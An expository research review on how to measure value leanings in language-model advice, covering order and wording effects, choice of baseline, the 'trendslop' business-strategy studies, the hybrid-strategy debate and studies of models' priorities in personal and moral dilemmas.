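3. Reword each dilemma and turn the question around. "Should the company tighten control?" and "Should the company free its teams?" ought to get opposite answers. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, found that every model they tested except GPT-4o tended to answer "no" to moral dilemmas, however the question assigned "yes" and "no". Such a model would seem to oppose whichever pole the question names.
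4. Vary the facts in both directions. One version might mention concealed losses, and another customers lost to slow refunds.
5. Collect free answers as well as forced choices, in which the model must pick one listed option. Sort the free answers into control, freedom, both and no recommendation.
6. Repeat the test on different versions of the model. Sauter and Schirmer found that newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic responded less to context than older ones, while newer Llama and DeepSeek models responded more.
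7. Compute an interval for each estimate, counting dilemmas and not runs.

Repeated answers to one dilemma are not independent. Didenko and colleagues ran most models 30 times on each of 225 dilemmas (one was a duplicate), which gave 6,750 answers per model. At a temperature of zero, the setting that makes a model's output least random, nearly all the repeats agreed, so the 30 answers to a dilemma carried about as much information as one. If a model picks control 75% of the time, the 95% confidence interval is about 1 percentage point either way with 6,750 independent answers, but about 6 points with 225. Detecting a difference of 3 points usually takes around 1,000 dilemmas.

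### Order and labels

Order effects are still common in recent models. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), eight models compared pairs of responses containing advertisements. Swapping the two responses produced inconsistent verdicts 31% of the time on average, and 24% of the time for the most consistent model.

The effect of option order also varies with the subject, so a researcher can't measure it once and subtract it everywhere. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between baby names, numbers and fictional cities, using 50 wordings and both orders. Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the first of two baby names 82% of the time, while GPT-5 Mini did so 51% of the time. With cities, GPT-5 Mini picked the first only 39% of the time. Models still favored certain options when the results were averaged over both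 orders. All five models preferred the larger of two numbers, in 70% to 79% of comparisons, although a larger number isn't a better answer.

An average order effect can hide how many individual answers depend on order. Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, prove that when every option appears equally often in every position, a standard measure of the effect is the product of two quantities. The flip rate is the share of questions where the choice changes with the order, and the positional skew is how unevenly the answers to those questions fall across positions. With two options, this product is the order effect in the opening example. If the model always gives the same answer to a dilemma in a given order, the 15 points could arise in either of these ways:

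- 30% of dilemmas flip, and the first option always wins: 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.15.
- 50% of dilemmas flip, and the first option wins in 80% of them: 0.50 × 0.30 = 0.15.

A manager using the model in the second line is more likely to get advice that depends on how they typed the question, even though both lines give the same leaning and order effect.

Ok and colleagues tested 41 models on 12 benchmarks and found that flips were concentrated in questions where the model gave its two leading options similar probabilities. Those benchmarks had right answers, but if the same holds for value tradeoffs, flips should be most common in the balanced cases that matter most for testing a leaning. Correcting for a model's preference for certain answer letters removed almost no flips. Combining each order with its reverse removed about a third, but in some of those cases the answer became consistently wrong.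 *Rotation Is Not Enough* (2026) likewise warns that averaging over orders does not correct a model's preferences and that low disagreement does not guarantee accuracy. Leaving the preferences uncorrected is acceptable when measuring a leaning, because the aim is to remove only the order effect.

GYROval presents each dilemma's options in a fixed order, which could distort its score. The score is the share of answers that favor one chosen pole, such as autonomy over obedience. That pole was the second option in 91.5% of the 141 dilemmas where the researchers could identify it automatically, so a model that simply preferred second options would get a high score. A pilot found no substantial order effect, but the researchers kept no record of its size or design. They plan to rerun part of the test in both orders.

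### Forced choices and free answers

People rarely ask an AI advisor to reply with only "A" or "B", so a forced choice may not predict the advice they get. *STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov et al., 2026) compared three ways of asking across 5,144 situations. Models rated each response separately, chose between responses shown in both orders, and wrote their own answers. For each method, the study ranked the ten Schwartz values by how strongly the models expressed them. The median correlation between rankings was 0.73 for ratings and choices, 0.50 for choices and written answers, and 0.43 for ratings and written answers.

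Part of that gap may come from the scoring, because the main program that identified values in the free answers found none in almost half of them, so these correlations are rough. But the study also gives a reason to expect a real gap, since in all 17 model setups with enough data, the model usually preferred its own earlier free answer to the responses the researchers supplied. If a model would suggest setting central spending limits and letting teams decide below them, a choice between "tighten control" and "free the teams" leaves out its actual advice.

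The answer options can even create a preference. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare the value of lives in 11 countries. The model chose the neutral option every time it was available, but when the researchers removed that option, a ranking of countries appeared. Both results are valid, but they measure different things: how GPT-4o ranks the countries when it must choose, and whether it chooses at all when it can decline. If a model recommends control only when it can't answer "it depends", most users would never encounter that leaning.

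Forced choices can still be informative. Jaipersaud and Creager found that the single-token choice of one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, almost perfectly predicted the action it took immediately afterward, though this is an easier test than predicting an essay of advice. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) found that the match between short and long answers varied with the number of arguments the model had to write. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) found that values endorsed on a questionnaire only weakly matched choices in concrete scenarios, both for ten models and for 47 people.

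### Wording and setting

Khan and colleagues also changed the format of 180 survey questions without changing their meaning, for example by listing the answers in reverse. The shifts were often larger than the typical difference between countries in how people answered the same questions. In a separate hiring exercise, asking models to explain themselves before rating cover letters changed the results most for long-term versus short-term orientation, one of the tensions managers bring to AI advisors. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" could change a model's moral judgments, and concluded that earlier findings about those judgments did not hold up.

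Later work suggests that the setting matters more than the wording. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had models make the same choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no setting. In one experiment, a Llama model compared pairs of countries on qualities such as "vibes". Changing the setting significantly altered its choices in 37% of comparisons between conditions. Paraphrasing did so in 10%, and changing the temperature in 5%. Chance alone would produce about 5% at the usual threshold for significance. These tests counted only choices that stayed the same when the options swapped places, which probably explains some of the difference from Khan and colleagues' results.

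Broad priorities were much steadier. In a second experiment with 50 outcomes, such as saving a life or receiving money, rankings from different settings had an average correlation of 0.96. But 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings. A test can therefore measure a model's general priorities reliably but estimate its leaning on one close question poorly. Asking the question without a setting also often produced outlying results, so it isn't a neutral baseline.

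The role that the prompt gives the model is an important part of the setting. Across the 20 models in GYROval, an average of 67% of answers favored the chosen pole when the model advised someone, 57% when it acted for them and 80% when it judged another person's behavior. Each role had its own dilemmas, which may explain some of the difference. Still, a researcher who wants to know how a model advises people should test it as an advisor.

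### Four zero points

The 25 points in the opening example are the distance from an even split. Measuring from a different starting point can change the size of a leaning and even its direction. The table uses invented figures for a model that recommends control in 75% of cases.

| Zero point | Share favoring control | The model's leaning |
|---|---|---|
| Even split | 50% | 25 points toward control |
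| Choices of surveyed managers | 80% | 5 points toward freedom |
| Judgment of an expert panel | 60% | 15 points toward control |
| Option with the best outcome | 75% | None overall |

Researchers often use an even split as the baseline, and it needs no outside data. *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026), for instance, treats a value as preferred when it wins more than half of its conflicts. But an even split is no more neutral than the equal weights in the manager's weighted sum. Using it assumes that the sampled cases are balanced overall, and the result depends on which options the test offers. If a test offers one way to tighten control and two ways to free the teams, choosing at random favors freedom two-thirds of the time.

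A model's leaning can be measured as the difference between its recommendations and people's choices. By this standard, a model that recommends the altruistic option 90% of the time has no leaning if 90% of people choose it too. The result depends on which people are used for comparison. A manager's employees, for example, may want more freedom than the company's directors do. Cheung and colleagues used a representative sample of 285 Americans and found that models were more altruistic than people when self-interest conflicted with the greater good.

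People can also provide a baseline for responsiveness, and a model may match them on this but not on the answers themselves, or the reverse. Sauter and Schirmer surveyed 132 people on 20 scenarios. GPT-4o-Mini agreed with them on 65% of the original scenarios, and a small model called OpenHermes agreed on only 35%. Yet when changes to the scenarios stressed benefits or suffering, OpenHermes's answers shifted more like people's than GPT-4o-Mini's did.

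It is also hard to judge a single piece of advice against the preferences of a divided population. If 60% of managers prefer control, a model that always recommends control matches the majority but never represents the other 40%. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) found that models drew on a narrower set of values than people did, especially in ambiguous cases.

Expert judgment is most useful for setting s. An experienced operations manager can say how much a new approval rule would slow down refunds, and several such managers can rate whether a case is balanced. As with the liver-transplant simulation, their expertise doesn't determine how much each goal should matter. If experts all recommend control, the researcher needs to check whether they agree about the facts or just share a priority.

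The option with the best outcome seems the most objective zero point for measuring a model's leaning. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* suggests that how well a bias performs in the world could determine whether to keep it. This works when people agree on what counts as success, but profit after one year and profit after ten may favor different sides of the tradeoff, and choosing between them requires weights that the question didn't specify. If everyone accepts one measure and the results clearly favor one option, the question had a right answer.

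A model's recommendations also have to match outcomes case by case. Suppose control turns out better in 75 of 100 companies, and a model recommends control to 75 of the 100. The totals agree, but the model could still have given the wrong advice to 50 companies, by recommending freedom to 25 that needed control and control to all 25 that needed freedom. Researchers should therefore publish the model's choice in every case along with its overall leaning. This also lets readers who prefer a different zero point recalculate the leaning.

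## What models recommend on business strategy

Models from competing developers usually pick the same option when they have to choose between two business strategies. The main evidence is a *Harvard Business Review* article, *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got “Trendslop” in Return* (Romasanta, Thomas and Levina, 2026), which tested seven models on seven two-sided questions. It coined "trendslop" for advice that follows management fashion instead of the company's circumstances.

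### Seven models and seven tensions

The models were ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Mistral and GPT-5, which the researchers reached through the interface that programmers use. Each model faced each of these forced choices 50 times:

| Tension | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration or exploitation | Look for new markets and breakthroughs | Get more out of the existing business |
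| Centralization or decentralization | Hold authority at head office | Give local units autonomy |
| Short term or long term | Secure this quarter's earnings | Invest over several years |
| Competition or collaboration | Take market share from rivals | Enlarge the market with partners |
| Radical or incremental innovation | Make risky, disruptive changes | Improve steadily at low risk |
| Differentiation or commoditization | Offer something unique at a higher price | Make a standard product at low cost |
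| Automation or augmentation | Replace workers with technology | Use technology to extend what workers can do |

Almost all the models recommended differentiation, augmentation and a long-term focus. They disagreed only on exploration versus exploitation. ChatGPT heavily favored exploration, while others leaned toward exploitation, according to a summary of the study in the University of Duisburg-Essen's *AI Strategy Consulting*.

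The researchers then ran more than 15,000 trials on GPT-5 alone to see whether better prompts would change its answers. They reversed the options, told the model that it was the manager, asked for pros and cons, and promised a reward for success. None of these changes lowered the share of answers favoring differentiation or augmentation by as much as 2%. On the other five tensions, answers generally moved by 22%, sometimes toward the model's usual choice and sometimes away from it. Most of this movement came from reversing the options, which made the usual choice 19% less likely.

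In more than 15,000 further trials, GPT-5 advised multinationals, tech startups, banks, healthcare organizations and nonprofits, with prompts ranging from a bare mention of the industry to a detailed description of the company. This context changed the answers by 11% on average, again in both directions. Detailed descriptions weakened the leanings but did not remove them. *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere* (Rogelberg, 2026) mixes up two parts of the study when it describes 15,000 simulations across seven models, because the large trials covered only GPT-5. How the other six models respond to better prompts or fuller descriptions is unknown.

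The article doesn't make clear whether its percentages are percentage points or fractions of the starting share. Suppose GPT-5 starts by choosing the long term 70% of the time. A drop of 22 points leaves 48%, which eliminates the leaning, while a drop of 22% of the starting share leaves 55%, so GPT-5 still favors the long term. If the starting share is 90%, the two readings give 68% and 70%, which is little different in practice.

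### What the results can and can't show

The leanings toward differentiation and augmentation are the most reliable, because reversing the order of the options barely changed them. The other five are less certain. If GPT-5 chose the long term 70% of the time in one order and 51% in the other, its average would be 60.5%, about 10 points above an even split rather than the 20 that the first order alone suggests. Romasanta and colleagues say that the direction of the bias "may itself be random", but they describe an order effect, which a manager can detect by asking again with the options reversed.

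They also treat an even split between differentiation and cost leadership as neutral, which is hard to defend because only one firm in a market can have the lowest costs, while many can be distinctive in different ways. A model given no other information about a company might therefore reasonably recommend differentiation most of the time. Its advice should change once it is told that the company already makes its product more cheaply than anyone else.

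The study did not test whether the option that models disfavored would have worked better. Romasanta and colleagues' two examples of success through low costs, Walmart and Costco, can't establish what the companies in the prompts should have done. Research on banks is more useful. *Critical competitive methods, generic strategies, and firm performance* found that banks pursuing low costs performed significantly better than banks with no clear strategy, while banks pursuing differentiation did not. This gives a model some reason to consider low costs when a bank asks, though the finding doesn't directly compare low costs with differentiation. The GPT-5 trials included banking, so results by industry would show whether the model considered low costs for banks.

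The option labels are another problem. "Commoditization" sounds like something that happens to a failing product, and the article describes it partly as accepting "price-taker status", meaning that the firm has no say over its prices. A firm with unusually low costs is in a much stronger position, because it can charge the same as its rivals and make more profit. Romasanta and colleagues recognize that words such as "augmentation" and "commoditization" imply praise or blame, but none of the prompt changes they describe replaced those words with plainer ones, such as "sell a standard product at the lowest price". We therefore can't tell from their results whether the models prefer distinctive products or avoid the word "commoditization". The labels probably don't explain everything, since "exploitation" sounds bad too and some models chose it.

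The context trials also don't show how well GPT-5 responds to decisive facts. Knowing that a company is a hospital or a startup seldom settles whether it should favor the short term, while knowing that it has three weeks of cash left usually would. The article reports that models favored the long term "regardless of the immediate urgency", but the contexts it describes are types of organization, with varying amounts of detail. A shift of 11% could mean that the model ignored important facts, or that the descriptions contained few facts that should have changed its recommendation.

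A small follow-up suggests that the choice of facts matters. *Strategy Trendslop as Parasitic Spontaneous Order* reports 240 runs with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on four of the tensions. A specific company description completely reversed GPT-4o's usual recommendation and raised its share of direct answers from 72% to 98%. The pilot used three kinds of prompt and averaged ten runs for each combination of model, tension and prompt, so its estimates are imprecise. But a complete reversal is hard to reconcile with the claim that context makes little difference.

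The pilot also tested asking the model to argue for the option it disfavors, a remedy Romasanta and colleagues recommend. Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed to do so in 75% of runs, and GPT-4o in 27.5%. Even when told to argue for aggressive competition, Claude kept recommending forms of collaboration. A manager who uses this method needs to check that the model made the opposing case.

Other studies support the finding that models agree with one another. Choi's *Exploring Bias and Flexibility in LLM Strategic Decision-Making* gave models six scenarios based on Tesla's history and found that they excessively preferred to lead through technology. Naming the company changed their choices. *When every AI model gives the same advice* (Neely, 2026) describes an experiment in which Cody Collier asked 65 models from 30 companies everyday questions and collected 127,918 answers. The models answered computer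 science 90% of the time when asked what to study. When asked where to put $10,000, they named an index fund in 98% of the answers that named anything. An index fund is sensible for many savers, so agreement alone doesn't show that advice is bad. It is harder to justify telling nearly everyone to study computer science without knowing what they are good at. Collier found that specific details about the person's situation shifted the answers, which is closer to the pilot's results than to those of the GPT-5 context trials.

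### Choosing a strategy and running a company

A model that recommends the long term when asked to choose between short-term and long-term options may act differently when it has to spend a budget. In *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?*, Allen and McDonald (2026) had 34 models run a battery company in a business school teaching simulation. The company initially gets about 80% of its revenue from an established battery and the rest from a newer type. Over eight simulated years, the model sets prices, forecasts sales and divides a limited research budget. Sales of the old battery drop around the fourth year, and the new one needs several years of funding before demand for it rises sharply.

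GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 invested too much in the old battery and scored below the average of 249 MBA students. At one point GPT-5 wrote that it would pause all research on the new battery because of its long lead times and poor fit with the current market. Romasanta and colleagues found nearly the opposite, that ChatGPT favored exploration and models in general favored the long term. Several lighter models from early 2025 beat the students by investing in both batteries.

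GPT-5's poor score partly reflects how Allen and McDonald weighted the results. They gave equal weight to total profit, total revenue and the new battery's revenue in the final year. GPT-5 did well on profit, so a scorer who cared mainly about profit would have ranked it higher. The standard prompt didn't tell the models which goal to pursue, but a misunderstanding about the goal explains little of the poor score, because GPT-5 improved only slightly when told to maximize revenue from the new battery while staying profitable. The pattern may not last, since the later GPT-5.2 ranked first in an easier version of the simulation, in which the company can't fire its manager.

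The two studies differ in too many ways to show exactly why their results diverge. One possible reason is that the label "long term" sounds attractive, while the simulation presents the long-term choice as research spending that lowers this year's profit. A manager who gives a model the company's accounts can't rely on the forced-choice results to predict which way it will lean.

Models' advice on collaboration can also differ from their behavior. Romasanta and colleagues expect models to recommend collaboration "again and again", whatever the company's problem. Affonso (2026) had 25 models play 38 strategic games and found cooperation rates from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The developer was the best predictor of how much a model cooperated, and the differences were unstable across model generations. Although cooperating in a game isn't the same as recommending an industry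 partnership, models that agree on the advice can act very differently when they negotiate for a company themselves.

### The hybrid trap

When Romasanta and colleagues let ChatGPT answer freely, it often recommended both options, such as differentiation together with low costs. They call this the "hybrid trap" and tell managers to treat any such recommendation as a red flag. Their reasoning comes from the strategy scholar Michael Porter.

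In 1980 Porter set out the generic strategies. A firm can seek an advantage through cost leadership, by producing more cheaply than its rivals, or through differentiation, by offering something buyers will pay extra for. It can pursue either in a broad market or concentrate on a narrow one, which Porter calls focus. A firm that fails to choose between low costs and differentiation ends up "stuck in the middle" and performs worse. The two approaches require different ways of operating. For example, low-cost production favors long runs of a few standard models, while custom products need frequent changes to the production line.

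Paradox theorists often give the opposite advice, because they study tensions in which each side depends on the other. This conflicts with Porter's warning less than it seems to, because his warning concerns how a firm competes in a market. It is most plausible when one product has to be both the cheapest and the most distinctive. It gives much less reason to choose between the short and long term, because a company that neglects either may not survive. Romasanta and colleagues suggest that the disagreement over exploration and exploitation may reflect "ambidexterity", the idea that a firm should be good at both. So for at least some of the tensions in their study, recommending both is not a sign of bad advice.

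### Do firms that combine low cost and differentiation do worse?

Even for low cost and differentiation, the evidence is mixed. Kay (1996), in *Oh Professor Porter, whatever did you do?*, uses figures from a database of businesses to argue that Porter was wrong. They show the average return on investment, in percent, by how a business's costs and quality compared with those of its competitors:

| Relative quality | Low cost | Medium cost | High cost |
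|---|---|---|---|
| High | 19.7 | 17.9 | 13.8 |
| Medium | 14.2 | 13.9 | 4.8 |
| Low | 11.7 | 6.8 | 3.4 |

Businesses in the exact middle earned 13.9%, about the same as those with high quality and high costs and slightly more than those with low quality and low costs. Businesses that combined high quality with low costs earned the most. Kay argues that Porter's warning is false if it means that a firm can't pursue both low costs and differentiation, and true but hardly worth saying if it means only that a firm has to be good at something.

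However, the table shows the positions businesses reached, not what they attempted. Some of those with low quality and high costs, which earned 3.4%, may have tried for both advantages and failed. Others may have earned 19.7% because they were well run and would have done well with any strategy. An AI advisor that recommends both is recommending the attempt, so a fair estimate of the risk would have to include every firm that tried.

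Campbell-Hunt (2000), in *What have we learned about generic competitive strategy?*, combined earlier studies and concluded that Porter's claim about performance "has yet to be supported". Some individual studies do support it. *Generic strategies and performance* found that manufacturers combining low costs with differentiation did worse financially than those that concentrated on one of them. Lee, Hoehn-Weiss and Karim (2021), in *Competing both ways*, studied US passenger airlines over two decades and found that low costs and a focus on a narrower group of customers could each raise profits, but combining them lowered profits. An airline that can already serve the whole market more cheaply than its rivals loses revenue when it limits itself to a small part of that market.

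The airline study concerns low costs combined with focus, so it offers little evidence about firms that sell better products to a broad market. It does show that two strategies that each work alone can interfere with each other. Whether they do depends on how they affect the same customers and costs. Researchers also need to distinguish firms that combine two strengths from firms that have neither. *Competitive Strategies and Firm Performance* (2009), a comparison of 164 Spanish firms, treats hybrid strategies and stuck-in-the-middle combinations as different groups. Managers need to make the same distinction when a model recommends pursuing both strategies.

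### Telling a both/and plan from a hedge

In the battery simulation, companies usually scored highest when they funded cheaper production of the old battery while making early, modest investments in the features of the new one that customers most wanted. Companies that spread their research money over too many projects made little progress on any of them. Those that moved to the new battery too soon ran out of the profits needed to finish developing it. All of these companies were doing "both", but their results depended on how much they spent, on what and when.

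A real both/and answer should therefore specify:

1. who is responsible for each side, and who decides when the two conflict;
2. how the company will divide its money, people and equipment;
3. what it will stop doing to make this possible;
4. when it will revisit the arrangement, and what result would change it.

The answer should also explain how each side helps the other. Otherwise the company may just be running two projects that compete for the same budget.

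Suppose a maker of office chairs asks whether to compete on low prices or distinctive products. One model replies:

> Pursue a balanced strategy. Keep costs competitive while investing in distinctive design, and encourage teams to work together so that efficiency and innovation reinforce each other.

Another replies:

> Keep the standard chair as your low-cost product and put the plant manager in charge of it. Spend 80% of next year's development budget on making it more cheaply. Give a team of six the other 20% to design a chair for hospital wards that uses the same frame. Drop the mid-priced range, which needs its own parts. If the two lines need the same machine, the managing director decides, and standard chairs normally come first. After twelve months, close the hospital line if it has fewer than three customers or has pushed up the cost of the standard chair.

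The first answer is a hedge because it doesn't name anyone, divide resources or require the company to give anything up. The company could follow it with almost any budget, and two directors who disagreed before reading it could each claim that it supported their view. A year later, nobody could tell whether the company had taken the advice.

The second answer meets all four criteria. It also explains how the two lines could support each other: the shared frame makes the hospital chair cheaper to produce, and extra orders for frames may lower the cost of the standard chair. Its budget leans toward low costs, which receive four-fifths of the money. A researcher who recorded only that both models recommended "both" would miss this leaning. A similar check on ChatGPT's free answers would show whether its preference for differentiation persists when it recommends a hybrid.

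The second answer could still be bad advice. Nothing in the chair maker's question supports an 80/20 split or a minimum of three customers, and a model can invent such figures as easily as it writes "balanced strategy". If the factory has no spare capacity, or hospital chairs need a different frame, the two lines would mostly interfere with each other, and choosing one would be better. A user can check the advice by giving the model those facts in a fresh conversation. If it returns the same plan and split, it probably didn't base the plan on the company's situation.

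## What models recommend on personal and moral dilemmas

A model that usually tells companies to think long term may lean differently when someone asks whether to drop a friend or leave a safe job. One study of personal and moral dilemmas finds that models put growth ahead of connection with other people, while another finds that models give more weight to concern for others when a choice becomes concrete. These findings seem to conflict, but both can be true because the studies compare different values.

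### Growth and connection on Reddit

*Growth First, Care Second?*, by Chen and colleagues, uses 5,728 real dilemmas from four Reddit advice forums: 3,095 from a forum for asking women, 389 from one for asking men, 1,760 from one on careers and 484 from one on friendship. In a typical dilemma, the writer is deciding between moving to a city and staying in a small town. GPT-4o named the main value behind each option, in this case fulfillment for moving and stability for staying. The researchers grouped the 2,288 values it named into four broad ones: growth, security, achievement and connection. Three models from 2024 and 2025 (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini 2.5 Flash) chose an option in every dilemma.

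The study scores each value by its winning rate. For two values i and j:

R_ij = (times the model picks i over j) / (dilemmas that set i against j)

A value's overall rate is the average of its rates against the other three values, so each opponent counts equally. Every win for one value is a loss for another, which means that the four overall rates must average 50%. The published differences between them therefore imply roughly these levels:

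| Value | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | 56% | 56% | 58% |
| Achievement | 51% | 55% | 53% |
| Security | 51% | 48% | 52% |
| Connection | 43% | 41% | 38% |

Connection came last for all three models. It trailed growth by a statistically significant margin in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and forum, all except DeepSeek on the men's forum. The gap was widest on the friendship forum, at about 33 to 35 points, and narrowest on the women's forum, at 7 to 13. Growth's smaller lead over security came largely from career questions, and on the women's forum growth and security were almost level.

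These gaps compare overall rates, so they don't show which value a model favors when growth and connection conflict directly. The rates for that pairing would. Suppose a model chooses growth over security 60% of the time, over achievement 60% of the time and over connection only 45% of the time. Growth's overall rate is 55%. If the model chooses connection over security and over achievement 35% of the time each, connection's overall rate is 42%, even though the model chooses it over growth 55% of the time. That 13-point gap is about the size of GPT-4o's.

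Chen and colleagues also reversed the order of the options, and about 92.5% of choices stayed the same. If the remaining 7.5% were spread evenly across the values, averaging both orders would move any winning rate by less than 4 points. Order therefore can't explain the overall gap between growth and connection, but it might explain GPT-4o's 4.5-point lead for growth over security.

The labels are less reliable. Each option gets only one value, although someone might move to a city both to grow and to be near a sister. GPT-4o also wrote the labels and was one of the models tested. Two researchers both accepted 92% of a sample of 800 labels, but they saw GPT-4o's justification for each one, and agreeing with a plausible explanation is easier than labeling from scratch.

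The study's biggest limitation is that it doesn't compare the models' advice with what people would advise. Someone who asks strangers whether to keep a friend has probably had trouble with that friend, so ending the friendship may be good advice in most of these cases. A model that recommended it could be responding to the facts. The replies that Reddit users gave to the same posts would be an obvious baseline.

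### Where developers' models differ

*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) looked for disagreement between models to find gaps in model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how their models should behave. The researchers started with 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations and drew 150,000 random pairs. For each pair, three models wrote a request that put the two values in conflict, along with two versions slanted toward one side. This produced over 410,000 scenarios, of which about 300,000 were distinct enough to draw different answers.

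Many scenarios are requests for text, such as a paragraph promising that moving to the cloud will halve a company's IT costs. Others could have come from an advice forum. In one, a parent of two has an offer to run a renewable energy startup, which would mean working 70 to 80 hours a week for several years.

Twelve models answered: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. The newest dated from mid-2025. For each of the two values in a scenario, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of possible answers from 0 (extreme opposition) to 6 (extreme favor) and placed every response on it. The disagreement score is the larger of the two standard deviations:

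D = max(SD of scores on value 1, SD of scores on value 2)

If six models score 5 on career success and the other six score 1, the standard deviation is 2, above the researchers' threshold of 1.5. Most of the models disagreed substantially with one another on more than 70,000 scenarios.

In the high-disagreement scenarios, responses from Claude models more often expressed ethical responsibility and intellectual integrity. Responses from OpenAI's models emphasized efficiency and technical excellence, and those from Gemini and Grok showed more emotional depth and critical thinking. Values such as business effectiveness and "personal growth and wellbeing" did not differ clearly between developers, although they appeared far more often in some individual models' responses than in others.

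A measure of disagreement can't detect a leaning that all the models share. If all twelve score 6 on growth, the standard deviation is zero and the scenario drops out of the analysis. The comparison of developers also filters out shared values, because Claude 4 Opus listed only what each response expressed distinctively. The models could therefore share a leaning much larger than these differences. In the original scores, an average far from 3 across all twelve models would be a sign of one, although Claude judged what counts as the midpoint of each scale.

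The study gives some evidence about why models diverge. Three judge models checked responses from the five OpenAI models for violations of OpenAI's specification. They flagged all five models in 1.1% of randomly chosen scenarios and in 5.1% of those where the models disagreed strongly. In some of these scenarios, the specification's principles conflict, for example when a request could serve either research or harm. However, the judges agreed only moderately with one another, so part of the ambiguity may come from their judgments.

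### A shared preference for consensus

*CCD-Bench* (Rahman and Salam, 2026) found a leaning that a disagreement score could easily miss. The benchmark contains 2,182 everyday dilemmas on subjects such as family, work and education. Each comes with ten one-sentence answers, one for each cultural region in GLOBE, a study of values and leadership in 62 societies. The answers don't name their regions. A model with no preference would choose each region's answer 10% of the time.

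All 17 models chose the Nordic answer most often, 20.2% of the time on average. The rate ranged from 16.1% for Cohere's Command R to 30.6% for Claude 4 Sonnet, and the Nordic answer was the most common choice in all seven subject areas. The models least often chose the answers for Eastern Europe and for the Middle East and North Africa, at just under 6% each. The order of the answers had little influence on the results, because each region's answer appeared equally often in every position.

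Rahman and Salam describe the Nordic answers as egalitarian and driven by consensus. When models explained their choices, they most often paired planning for the future with achieving results. They cited assertiveness only about 5% of the time. This pattern resembles the preference for long-term and collaborative strategies in business advice.

Rahman and Salam also call the models' outlook Western-centric, but that description fits the ranking less well. Sub-Saharan African answers came third, at 11.5%, slightly ahead of those for the English-speaking "Anglo" region. A dislike of hierarchy and confrontation would explain the ranking better than geography.

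The wording of the answers is another possible explanation. OpenAI's o3 wrote all ten answers to every dilemma, in English. Human reviewers checked that each was reasonable and distinct, but nobody tested whether people find them equally attractive. If o3 writes more persuasively when asked for Nordic advice, the models may be choosing the Nordic answers because they are better written. Showing the answers to people from all ten regions would help separate the two explanations.

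### From ideals to concrete choices

*Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* tests more recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Its CFProbe method compares what a model endorses in the abstract with what it recommends in a concrete conflict. Each of the ten models first rated how closely 40 short portraits of people matched its own principles. It then answered 1,440 questions built from conflicts between opposing values in Schwartz's circle. GPT-4o scored how strongly each answer expressed the two conflicting values on a scale from 1 to 6, and the researchers centered the scores on each model's average.

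In the concrete conflicts, benevolence and tradition rose in all ten models, by an average of 0.64 and 0.78 points respectively, and self-direction rose in eight. Conformity and power fell in nine models, and universalism (concern for all people and for nature) fell in eight. The researchers interpret this as a move from broad ideals to practical priorities.

Part of the shift may come from the change of test, since a portrait presents a value on its own, while a conflict sets it against another value. Although tradition gained the most, it ranked only sixth of the ten values in the concrete conflicts, and universalism ranked second despite losing half a point.

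The researchers then asked the models to answer as a person with a stake in the conflict, such as a national strategist or an environmentalist. They expected a value to score highest when the role supported it, lower with no role, and lowest when the role opposed it. This order held strictly in 93 of 100 combinations of model and value. Four of the others were ties and three were small reversals. When the researchers told GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max to let one value govern all their decisions, that value came first in all 20 cases.

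This shows that a user can easily get a model to argue for a different side, which is what a model that follows instructions should do. The position of the answer with no role is more informative about the default leaning. These are averages of the published scores for the ten models:

| Value | Role supports it | No role | Role opposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 2.29 | 2.07 | −0.59 |
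| Security | 2.30 | 1.85 | 0.72 |
| Self-direction | 1.85 | 1.30 | −0.33 |
| Achievement | 1.40 | −0.66 | −1.05 |
| Power | 1.34 | −1.69 | −1.86 |

When given no role, the models favored benevolence almost as much as when they spoke for someone who champions it, and disfavored power almost as much as when they spoke for its opponents.

The models also criticized some values less readily than others. The researchers asked each model to assess the claim that prioritizing a value can cause harm, then scored its attitude toward that value from −2 to 2. No model scored below zero on self-direction or universalism. Five models scored zero or higher on security and benevolence, and all ten scored below zero on the other six values. Power and conformity averaged slightly below zero even when the prompt invited praise.

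A model that defended a value in discussion didn't always prioritize it in an emergency. When a prompt demanded an immediate choice and ruled out compromise, all ten models gave security more priority, and seven gave self-direction less. A user who tells an advisor that a decision can't wait may therefore get more cautious advice.

### Why benevolence wins in one study and connection loses in the other

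Benevolence was DeepSeek-V3.2's highest-scoring value in the concrete conflicts of the CFProbe test, while connection was the lowest-scoring value for the closely related DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp in the Reddit test. Differences between two such similar models are unlikely to explain this contrast.

The values that each dilemma sets against each other matter more. CFProbe tests benevolence only against power and achievement. In one scenario, an athlete is about to break a world record when a rival collapses, perhaps from a heart attack. Hardly anyone would advise the athlete to keep running. In the Reddit dilemmas, connection also competes with growth and security. A model that ranks connection above power but below growth will therefore favor connection in CFProbe and reject it for growth on Reddit, with the same priorities in both.

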